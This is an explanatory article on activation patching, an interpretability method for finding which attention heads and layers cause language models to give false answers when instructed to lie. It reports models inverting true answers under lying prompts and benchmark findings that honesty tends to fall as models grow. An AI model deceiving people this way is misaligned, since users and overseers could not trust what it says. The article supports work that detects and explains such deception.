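# Activation patching to find the components behind a language model's truthful or deceptive answers

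## What is being looked for inside a model that gives a false answer?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network cause a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input, stores the numbers that an internal part produces, and then substitutes them for that part's numbers while the network processes a different input. If the output changes, the part matters to it. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain how neural networks behave by studying their internal computations. Since 2023, researchers have also used it to study why a language model gives false answers to questions it can answer correctly.

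The research post *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* describes an experiment on Llama-2-70b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, using only statements that the model judges correctly under ordinary conditions. One statement was that the Earth is 4.54 billion years old. When an instruction above the question told the model to answer "in a lying manner", it replied that the statement was false and that the Earth was at most 6,000 years old. Across a set of such statements, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, got more than 95% correct answers from the same model with their best honest prompts and often less than 5% with their best lying prompts.

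The two runs use the same weights and the same question, and differ only in the instruction. Their computations diverge somewhere between input and output, so that one ends in "True" and the other in "False". The task is to find where they diverge and which parts of the network cause the different answers.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next. For a true/false question, the scores that matter most are those for "True" and "False". The logit difference, which is one of these scores minus the other, measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the other.

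Between the tokens and the logits stands a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers (8,192 of them in Llama-2-70b-chat), and every layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as an equation, which in a slightly shortened notation reads:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the vector at a given position after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention, and m(l) is the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). The starting vector h(0) encodes the token and its position. Written out for all L layers, the equation becomes one long sum:

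h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

The model computes its logits from h(L) at the last position. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Describing a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) in these terms goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

An MLP acts on one position at a time, while attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and the layer's attention output is the sum of their outputs (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022, *Interpretability in the Wild*). GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and Llama-2-70b-chat has 64 heads in every layer. One part of a head's weights determines which earlier positions it draws on, and another part determines what it writes into the stream.

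The instruction to lie comes near the beginning of the text, and the answer comes at the end. Only attention moves information between positions, so the instruction can affect the answer only through attention heads, which is one reason so many of the searches concentrate on them. Activations are also commonly measured at the last position before the answer, because any information that affects the answer has to end up there. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), for example, takes its activations from the last position before the model produces "True" or "False".

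A component is a part of the network whose output an experimenter can replace separately, usually one attention head or one MLP layer. Its activation is the vector it produces on a given input. Each component adds its output to the residual stream as a single term in a sum, so an experimenter can replace that term without changing the other components in the same layer. But later components take the altered stream as input, so the change spreads, and its effect on the answer can be much larger or smaller than one would expect from the term alone.

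A circuit is a subset of a model's components, sometimes with the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. A direction is a vector in the residual stream along which activations shift when some concept changes. In *Representations in Motion*, for example, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) subtract the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones, or the reverse, and call the resulting vector the factuality direction.

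### Truthfulness, honesty and "lying"

A false answer alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the right answer or had it internally but lost it before the output. Campbell and colleagues adopt a distinction from earlier work between a truthful model, which avoids asserting false statements, and an honest model, which avoids asserting statements it does not "believe", meaning statements it does not internally represent as true.

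A model can be honest or truthful without being both. Suppose a model learned the wrong date for a battle in training. If it reports that date, it is honest but untruthful. If it is instructed to lie and gives a different date that happens to be right, it is truthful but dishonest.

Large-scale measurements also separate honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, then establish its belief by asking about the same fact neutrally several times. They count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. They leave open whether models believe anything in the human sense, and use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives without pressure, provided that it stays consistent across related questions. Across 27 models available in early 2025, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank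 correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test of accuracy therefore cannot replace a test of honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true. Looking inside the model is one way to gain that insight.

The patching studies use a less demanding definition of "lying" than the benchmark does. Ren and colleagues follow a philosophical definition that also requires the speaker to intend the hearer to accept the falsehood, and they exclude obvious role-play from their data because it may not produce real deceit. In most patching experiments, the experimenter asks for the false answer and nobody is deceived. Instructed lying means only that a model answers a question falsely because the prompt asks it to, when it would otherwise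 answer correctly.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) computes the probability of lying and the probability of hallucination (false output due to lack of knowledge) with the same formula, one minus the probability of the correct token. The only difference is that, for lying, an extra prompt tells the model to answer wrongly. This definition assumes nothing about conscious intent or motive. Campbell and colleagues describe their setting as a toy scenario, but it allows a clean comparison between two runs.

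### Why accuracy far below chance matters

A model's wrong answers can show that it had information about the right ones. On 100 statements, half true and half false, a model with no information about them will get about 50 right, whether it guesses or always says "False". The probability of getting five or fewer right by pure guessing is about 6 in 10²³, so a model that scores 5% must have had the relevant information. Reversing its answers would raise its score to 95%, so its output separates true statements from false ones as well as that of a model that is right 95% of the time. Campbell and colleagues conclude that a model far below chance must first estimate whether the statement is true and then negate the result. They also measure accuracy separately on true and false statements, because a preference for the word "False" could obscure the result. With their best lying prompts, accuracy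 is close to zero on both halves.

This is a good argument, but it depends on how the questions are chosen. If one collects only questions that a model gets wrong, its accuracy on them is below chance by construction. Yang and colleagues, who study hallucination, collect questions on which at least eight of ten sampled answers are incorrect, and the low accuracy that results doesn't show that the model inverted the truth. Campbell and colleagues instead kept statements that a smaller model of the same family, Llama-2-7b-chat, had judged correctly with a probability above 0.85, so ignorance was unlikely to explain the larger model's false answers.

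In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) tested BERT, a language model from Google, on whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "they are holding flowers" implies "they are holding plants", and adding "not" to both sentences reverses the implication. BERT was right 94.4% of the time without "not" but only 2.2% of the time with it, where chance was 50%. It had treated the sentences as though "not" were absent, rather than working out the correct answer and then flipping it. Near-zero accuracy therefore proves that a model uses the information that determines the answer, but not that it first computed the correct answer and then negated it.

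Instructed lying is a stronger case than the BERT one, because the same model answers the same statements correctly when the instruction changes. A model could still, in principle, reach the false answer without computing the true one, so Yang and colleagues examined the intermediate layers, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the early and middle layers, true and false statements form separate clusters under both the honest and the lying prompt, and the factuality directions computed for the two conditions are roughly parallel. In later layers, the direction in the lying condition rotates past a right angle until it is nearly opposite to the honest one. The inversion argument predicts this sequence. Hallucinated answers did not show this pattern. True and false statements were less cleanly separated, and no single direction described the difference well.

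By contrast, *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* reports that the small model Qwen-1.8b-chat did not lie when asked to, at least with the one prompt tested, and that its two directions stayed almost parallel through the last layer.

### Reading a value and using it

Patterns of this kind are correlations, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge about their own. Probe results are correlations too. A probe, the usual tool for reading information out of a network, is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property, such as whether the statement in the prompt is true. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that place in the network, but the network may not use it.

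Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. It has three internal units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the middle unit and gives the other two a weight of zero, so those two don't affect it. On the input 1, 2, 3 the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j on every input, and a researcher could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to the result.

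An intervention refutes this. When the network runs on 4, 5, 6, the same unit holds 9. If the network built its answer from that unit, inserting the 9 during the run on 1, 2, 3 would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but the output stays at 6. Inserting the middle unit's value of 15 instead changes the output to 15.

Like the probe on i + j, a probe that detects truth in a language model may be perfectly accurate and still read an activation that no later component depends on. The only way to find out is to change the activation and see whether the answer changes.

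### Where the method comes from

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) borrowed mediation analysis from statistics, where it is used to separate direct from indirect effects. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches for which patients take aspirin, which has its own effect. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", the model in their example assigns 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he", and the preference reverses when "man" replaces "nurse". To measure one neuron's contribution, they keep "nurse" in the text and set that neuron to the value it would have had with "man". In a related experiment on attention in GPT-2 small, intervening on only 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. Vig and colleagues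 point out that researchers can run the same model on the same sentence with any change they choose, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

In a paper on negation that same spring, Geiger and colleagues swapped internal vectors between two inputs and called this an interchange intervention. In 2021 they turned it into a test of whether a network carries out a specified algorithm, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gave it a general formal definition.

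Two papers from 2022 developed activation patching into the form later used to study lying. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. They had a model complete a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", added noise to the vectors for the subject so that the model lost the answer, and then restored single internal states to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. A year later, Campbell and colleagues applied the technique to a model instructed to lie.

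## How is one patching experiment run, and what does its result show?

A patching experiment needs two prompts that lead the same model to different answers, such as the honest and lying versions of the question about the age of the Earth. To find out whether a particular attention head contributes to the difference, a researcher can follow the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, lay out in six steps. Applied to this case, they are:

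1. Choose two prompts that differ in the matter of interest, here the instruction.
2. Choose the component to patch, here the head.
3. Run the model on the honest prompt (the source run) and store the head's activation.
4. Run it on the lying prompt (the target run), overwrite the head's activation with the stored one, and let the run continue.
5. Compare the scores for "True" and "False" with those of an ordinary lying run.
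6. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that handle the language. In the lying experiment, only the instruction differs between the two runs. A component that retrieves the age of the Earth the same way in both will have no effect when patched, even if the answer depends heavily on it. To find it, one would keep the instruction fixed and change the statement.

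### Measuring the effect

Researchers usually express the result as a fraction of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

effect = (patched − target) / (source − target)

Each term is a logit difference, here the score for "True" minus the score for "False". Suppose it is +4 in the honest run and −6 in the lying run, and patching the head's honest-run output into the lying run raises it to −1. The effect is (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5. Patching this one head closes half the gap between the two runs, although the model still answers "False".

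An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the source run's logit difference. Values outside this range are also valid, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A patched logit difference of +6 gives an effect of 1.2, which means the patch overshot, and −8 gives −0.2, which means it pushed in the wrong direction. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) leaves such values unchanged and adapts the formula to answers of several tokens by summing the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens.

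The fraction becomes unstable when the two unpatched runs give nearly the same result, because the denominator is then close to zero. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found a similar problem in a related ratio, the share of a model's logit difference that a circuit reproduces. On some prompts this ratio reached tens of thousands of percent. Averaging the ratios across prompts also gave substantially higher figures than dividing the average numerator by the average denominator.

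A patch can also produce a large effect by destroying whatever the model uses to choose between the answers. If this left both answers equally likely, the logit difference would be 0 and the effect 0.6, which looks like a good result. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately. A rise in the score for "True" is better evidence that the patch carried the right information than a fall in the score for "False" alone.

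### Denoising and noising

The experiment described so far copies activations from the run with the wanted answer into the run without it, which researchers call denoising. In noising, the researcher copies activations from the lying run into the honest run and looks for patches that break the correct answer. The formula stays the same, but the honest run is now the target.

Denoising and noising give different information when components depend on each other. In denoising, all components before the patch and all others alongside it are in their lying state, while in noising they are in their honest state.

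Suppose two heads, A and B, feed a later component that can raise the logit difference from −6 to +4. In an AND arrangement, it does so only if both heads have their honest activations, while in an OR arrangement one is enough. In a simple sum, each head with its honest activation adds 5 to the logit difference. The table gives the logit difference after each patch, with the effect in brackets. Patching B alone gives the same numbers as patching A alone.

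| Arrangement | Heads patched | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | A | −6 (0) | −6 (1) |
| AND | A and B | +4 (1) | −6 (1) |
| OR | A | +4 (1) | +4 (0) |
| OR | A and B | +4 (1) | −6 (1) |
| Sum | A | −1 (0.5) | −1 (0.5) |
| Sum | A and B | +4 (1) | −6 (1) |

In the AND case, denoising one head at a time finds neither head, because the other still has its activation from the lying run. Noising finds both. In the OR case, denoising finds both heads and noising finds neither, because the other head still has its activation from the honest run, which is enough to keep the answer correct. The two methods give the same result only when the heads' effects add.

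A network can build such arrangements using ReLU, a common operation that turns negative numbers into zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) expresses an OR of two inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). This equals 0 if both inputs are 0, and 1 otherwise. The corresponding AND is ReLU(x + y − 1).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They classed a connection between components as AND if they found it only by noising, as OR if they found it only by denoising, and as additive if they found it both ways. Then they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection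 did little. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. Almost all the OR connections came from components with the same function, which fits the idea that those components are interchangeable. Additive connections contributed most to the output, so in this model much of the effect can be found by either noising or denoising.

In a study of lying, the direction of patching can affect which heads are found. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to make the model lie (an OR). The model then answers honestly only if both heads are in their honest state (an AND). Patching honest activations into the lying run one head at a time will miss both heads, because the unpatched head still makes the model lie. Patching lying activations into the honest run one head at a time will find each of them.

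### Sufficiency and necessity

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a successful denoising patch as evidence that the patched activations are *sufficient* to restore a behaviour, and a successful noising patch as evidence that they are *necessary* to maintain it. Here, activations are sufficient if patching them in restores the honest answer when everything else starts out as it was under the lying prompt, and necessary if replacing them removes the honest answer when everything else starts out as it was under the honest prompt. Neither property implies the other, as the AND and OR cases show.

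A component that is sufficient in a patching experiment can also depend on earlier components, because its restored activation already carries the results of their computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". With random words as the other prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings (the vectors that encode the words at the start of the run) as necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. The neuron's stored activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so restoring the neuron is enough without also restoring the head.

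In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives an effect of 1, since the model computes its logits from that vector. A large denoising effect late in the network may therefore show only that information about the answer is present there.

Zhao also warns that a successful patch doesn't prove that the component is the only cause, and that a component may still matter even if patching it has no effect. The patch may fail because the copied value is incompatible with its new context, or because other components do the same job, including backups that become active only when something else fails. Conclusions from patching also hold only for the kind of prompts tested. A head needed for honest answers to short true/false statements may not be needed for them in a long conversation.

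### What to put in the component's place

The value from a matched prompt is one possible replacement. The simplest alternative, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. But zero has no special meaning for most components, and using it removes everything the activation carried. Mean ablation replaces the activation with the component's average over a set of prompts. This keeps whatever is constant across the set, such as the fact that the text is English or that a one-word answer should follow, and removes what varies.

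Inserting zeros instead of a value from another input can change which parts belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program: at each position, it outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection matters only because it carries the characters' positions, which are the same for every input of the same length. Inserting the connection's value from another input leaves the positions intact, so the connection seems unimportant, whereas inserting zeros deletes them and the program fails. Both results are correct answers to different questions, and Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task.

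Meng and colleagues' causal tracing adds random Gaussian noise to the input rather than to a component, so it produces a corrupted run without a second prompt. The outcome is sensitive to the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with only slightly less noise than the original amount, the model can still recover the correct completion.

A matched prompt largely avoids these problems because both runs process ordinary text, but the patched run still combines activations from the two. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from the origin. Each coordinate came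 from a real run, but the model would never produce the combination by itself. Such a departure can be harmless if later layers ignore it, or misleading if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

### Why "the answer flipped" is a poor measure

Suppose now that four heads contribute to the difference between honest and lying answers, each adding 2.5 to the logit difference. The table shows what happens as a researcher patches them into the lying run one after another, assuming for simplicity that "True" and "False" are the only possible answers.

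| Heads patched | Logit difference | Probability of "True" | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | False | 0 |
| 1 | −3.5 | 2.9% | False | 0.25 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | False | 0.5 |
| 3 | +1.5 | 82% | True | 0.75 |
| 4 | +4 | 98% | True | 1 |

Accuracy changes only when the logit difference crosses zero. If the researcher patches each of the four heads separately, accuracy stays at zero and every head seems irrelevant. If the researcher patches one head and then adds the others one at a time, the third seems to cause the whole change in accuracy, although any other head added third would have had the same result.

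Probability reflects the smaller changes but distorts their size. Adding 2.5 to the logit difference raises the probability by about 3 percentage points for the first head and 55 for the third. The logit difference itself rises equally for each head, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logits depend on that sum almost linearly. It also stays the same when a component raises both answers' logits equally, for example by making a one-word answer more likely.

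KL divergence compares the complete output distributions. If P is the source run's distribution over tokens and Q the patched run's, it is the sum over all tokens of P × log(P/Q), and it is zero only if the two are identical. It would therefore detect a patch that makes the model begin an unrelated sentence, which the logit difference between "True" and "False" might not show. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour under study. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trust the logit difference most when the metrics give different results. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit, when the question is whether the model answers correctly.

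### How much the choices matter in practice

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is the first systematic comparison of these options. It uses only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and compares Gaussian noise with swapping the key words for similar ones.

One test of factual recall used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Gaussian noise gave a clear peak in the effect around layer 16, while replacing words gave almost none. Across different numbers of patched layers, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with replaced words. But when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. Patching five layers together produced a peak 1.75 times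 as high as the sum of the effects of patching them singly, so a result for a group of layers cannot be assumed to hold for any one of them.

In a second set of experiments, Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts to study the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for completing a sentence with the right name. Its few "name mover" heads copy the name they attend to into the output. On clean prompts, their attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. Under Gaussian noise, they split their attention between the correct name (0.26) and the other name (0.21), which suggests that noise disrupted the heads' normal operation as well as removing information. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a word replacement (an effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative.

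The choice of metric also mattered. Logit difference revealed a head in this circuit that works against the correct answer, but probability did not. The correct name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching the head could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out. Probability would likewise miss a head that pushes the model further from the truth in a lying run where "True" starts at 0.2%, because patching that head could lower the probability by at most 0.2 percentage points.

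The result even depended on which word Zhang and Nanda replaced. Most of their methods found only one of the three name movers when they replaced the repeated name, but most found all three when they replaced the two names at the beginning.

They recommended matched replacements and the logit difference, and both have since become common. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, uses two kinds of matched prompt, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. Patching in both directions has also become common. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applies denoising and noising to every pair of prompts, first by layer and then by position. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score other models' answers, includes both directions and zero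 ablation.

There is still no single standard procedure. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference when they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. Miller and colleagues re-tested the circuit with other reasonable replacements, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Such a percentage therefore means little without a full description of the procedure.

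### Positions, and prompts of unequal length

A head produces an activation at every token position, so the researcher also has to decide where to patch. Patching all positions at once shows whether the head matters anywhere in the text, and patching one position shows whether it matters there. Adding up separate scores across positions can be misleading. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that positive and negative scores can cancel out, and that a connection with small scores at many positions can outrank one with a large score at a single position. In GPT-2 small, correcting for either problem changed about 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, compared with about 4% when they changed only the data sample.

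The experimenter must also choose which token position to copy each activation to. Honest and lying system prompts rarely have the same number of tokens, and if one is three tokens longer, every word of the question after it shifts by three places. Matching tokens by position number would then insert the activation for one word at the position of another.

One solution is to write prompts of equal length, as Zhang and Nanda did for their pairs. This lets one patch every position but limits which instructions one can test. Another is to match positions by their role in the text. Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and then pool the scores for each label. This lets one compare examples of different lengths, although the two prompts within a pair still need matching positions. *Interpreting Model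 Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) groups tokens by role and patches the question tokens, "filler" tokens such as line breaks, or both together.

The honest and lying prompts contain the same question, so its tokens match one to one when counted from the end. Patching only these tokens leaves the instruction's activations in place, so it misses whatever the model computes there, and later heads can still take information directly from the lying instruction. A weak effect from patching the question's tokens in an early layer may therefore mean only that the information about lying has not yet reached them.

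## How does a search over components arrive at a circuit?

Each patch tests one component, but Llama-2-70b-chat has more than 5,000 attention heads, and an answer usually depends on several of them at once. Finding a circuit therefore takes many patches and a rule for deciding from the results which components to include. Different rules can produce different circuits for the same model and prompts.

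Suppose that four heads, A, B, C and D, affect the answer. In the lying run, the logit difference (honest answer minus false one) is −3.5. Patching in A's activation from the honest run adds 2, and so does patching B. Patching C adds 2 only if A is patched too. D works against the honest answer, and patching it subtracts 1. In one formula:

m = −3.5 + 2a + 2b + 2ac − d

Each lowercase letter is 1 if its head is patched and 0 if not. The model answers honestly when m is above zero. With all four heads patched, m is 1.5.

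### One component at a time

The simplest search is a sweep:

1. Patch one component and record the change in the logit difference.
2. Undo the patch and move on to the next component, until each one has a score.
3. Rank the components by score and keep those above a threshold, or a fixed number from the top.

In the example, A and B score 2, C scores 0 and D scores −1. No single patch produces the honest answer, since the best one reaches a logit difference of only −1.5. Keeping the top two, A and B, gives a logit difference of 0.5. If the researcher wants three heads, ranking by signed score adds C, while ranking by absolute score adds D, which lowers the logit difference to −0.5. The same problem arises in real models. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a circuit-discovery competition, reports that ranking connections by absolute score can select too many negative ones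 and make the circuit a worse match for the model.

The four scores add up to 3, but patching all four heads raises the logit difference by 5, and the extra 2 comes from A and C acting together. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of patching any set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every pair and larger group in the set, and a sweep measures none of these interaction terms.

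The ranking also depends on the direction of patching. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored every head in GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising on completing a sentence with the right name. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 when the second prompt only swapped the names. The correlation fell to 0.51 with three unrelated names, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. The researchers show that interactions tend to grow with the distance between the activations in the two runs, which is a reason to keep the honest and lying prompts as similar as possible.

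### Blocks of layers first, then heads

In a large model it can save time to start with big pieces:

1. Patch a block of neighbouring layers all at once.
2. Shift the block by one layer and repeat, until the blocks have covered the network.
3. Take the block with the largest effect and search inside it with a finer method.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this order as a rule of thumb, leaving individual connections until last. The risk is that the choice of block boundaries limits what the finer search can find. If A and B are in one block and C and D in the other, patching the first block gives 0.5 and patching the second gives −4.5, so the researcher never looks at C. If A and C share a block, that block scores higher and the researcher never looks at B. If A and D share a block, patching neither block produces the honest answer. The higher-scoring block then contains B and C, but C has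 no effect because A isn't patched with it.

One finer method is leave-one-out:

1. Patch every head in the block.
2. Return one head to its activation from the lying run, leaving the others patched, and measure the result.
3. Patch that head again and repeat with the next one.
4. Keep the heads whose absence makes the result worse.

Leave-one-out on all four heads starts from a logit difference of 1.5. Removing A lowers it to −2.5, because C's contribution disappears as well. Removing either B or C lowers it to −0.5. Removing D raises it to 2.5, so leave-one-out drops D and keeps A, B and C. Campbell and colleagues searched for lying heads by starting with a five-layer block and then applying leave-one-out, and they also found that the selected heads worked better than the whole block.

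Leave-one-out finds C because A is already in place when the researcher tests C. In the OR arrangement, however, it wrongly discards both heads.

### Greedy addition

A greedy search builds the set up from nothing:

1. Try each head alone and keep the one with the largest effect.
2. Try every remaining head together with those already chosen, and add the best.
3. Repeat until the set reaches a chosen size or the answer changes.

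In the example, A and B tie for first place. After A, adding either B or C raises the logit difference to 0.5 and makes the answer honest. After B, only adding A does so. A search that stops once the answer is honest therefore ends with A and B or with A and C, depending on how the researcher breaks ties. A search that continues for as long as the logit difference improves ends with A, B and C at 2.5 and leaves out D.

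Greedy addition can show that C helps once A is present, which a sweep cannot. It would still miss both heads in an AND arrangement, where two heads have an effect only together, because neither would ever be the best head to add next. *Can LLMs Lie?* uses this search to choose 12 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but sets heads to zero instead of patching them.

### Path patching: testing one connection

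These searches say which heads matter, but not how they affect each other. Ordinary patching changes the input of every later component, while path patching changes the input of only one. If u is the earlier component and v the later one, v receives

stream − u(target) + u(source)

while all other components receive the ordinary stream. Whatever v then computes passes on through the network as usual. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HydraHead*, describe the result as the earlier head's contribution along that specific path.

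Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components for which ordinary patching can give identical results. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output through a direct connection, while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or cancels the signal.

The direction of patching also affects which connections a search finds. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, denoising needs to restore only the connections from "Nobel" to the attention head and from "Peace" to the neuron. Noising everything outside the circuit must leave those two connections intact, as well as the one from the head to the neuron. A successful denoising experiment may therefore find only a cross-section of the circuit and miss the later connections.

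### Pruning connections backwards

Conmy and colleagues turned the testing of connections into an automatic search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and removes what it can:

1. Run the model on the original prompt with every connection intact, and store its activations on a contrasting prompt.
2. Start at the output. For each connection leading into it, substitute the value from the contrasting prompt.
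3. Compute the KL divergence between the original model's output and the new one. If the substitution raises it by less than a threshold, make the substitution permanent. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Move to the next component back and do the same, until the search reaches the input.

The connections that still carry their original values form the circuit.

For the four heads, the original is the run with all of them patched, assuming that each head has one connection to the output and that the two answers are the only possible ones. Cutting D's connection moves the logit difference from 1.5 to 2.5, which gives a KL divergence of 0.06. With a threshold of 0.05, D stays. The other three also stay, because cutting any of them gives a KL divergence of at least 0.4.

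With a threshold of 0.1, the resulting circuit depends on the order in which the search tests the components. If it tests D first, it removes D. Removing C next lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to 0.5 but raises the KL divergence by only 0.03, because 0.5 is almost as close to the original output as 2.5 was. The search therefore removes C too, which leaves A and B. If it tests B before C after removing D, A and C remain. If it tests D last, it keeps A, B and C and removes only D.

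### Replacing runs with gradients

Connections greatly outnumber components. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, counted 195,865 in Qwen 3 8B from the layer where their intervention began, and testing each one separately over a set of prompts takes a very long time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses the gradient, which states how fast the logit difference m would change with a small change in each activation. For a component with activation z:

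effect ≈ (z(source) − z(target)) · ∂m/∂z

The gradient comes from the target run, and the dot denotes a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. One backward pass gives the gradients for all components, so two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts replace thousands of patches. For a connection between components, edge attribution patching (EAP) takes the dot product of the change in the earlier component's output and the gradient at the later component's input.

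The formula is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the network's response is nonlinear. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(x − 1) and the patch moves x from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Patching in the opposite direction, from 3 to 0, gives an estimated change of −3 when the true change is −2. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) names two common sources of error: saturation, where a small change has no effect although a large one would, and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before components read it.

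Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the gradient over T points between the two runs:

effect ≈ (z(source) − z(target)) · (1/T) Σ ∂m/∂z at step i, for i = 1 to T

For the ReLU unit, five evenly spaced steps give 2.4 and ten give 2.1. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such methods, used five steps. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the model's input gradually from one prompt to the other, which takes T passes. Another, EAP-IG-activations, moves the activations one layer at a time, so it needs T passes per layer.

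In the four-head example, suppose each letter in the formula can take any value from 0 to 1. The gradients in the lying run are 2 for A, 2 for B, 0 for C and −1 for D, the same values as in the sweep. If all four heads move together towards their honest activations, the gradients averaged along the way are 3, 2, 1 and −1, which add up to the full change of 5. The joint effect of A and C is now split between them, so C receives a positive score.

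### What each search costs

In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, greedily selecting 12 of the 1,024 heads takes 1,024 + 1,023 + … + 1,013 = 12,222 evaluations. Each evaluation covers the whole prompt set, so 200 prompts would require about 2.4 million runs. The table compares the searches for a model of this size, excluding the run that stores the source activations.

| Search | Evaluations of the whole prompt set |
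|---|---|
| Sweep over all heads | 1,024 |
| Blocks of five layers, then leave-one-out in one block | 28 + 160 = 188 |
| Greedy addition of 12 heads | 12,222 |
| Every possible set of 12 heads | about 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Backward pruning | one per connection |
| Attribution patching | 1, plus a backward pass |
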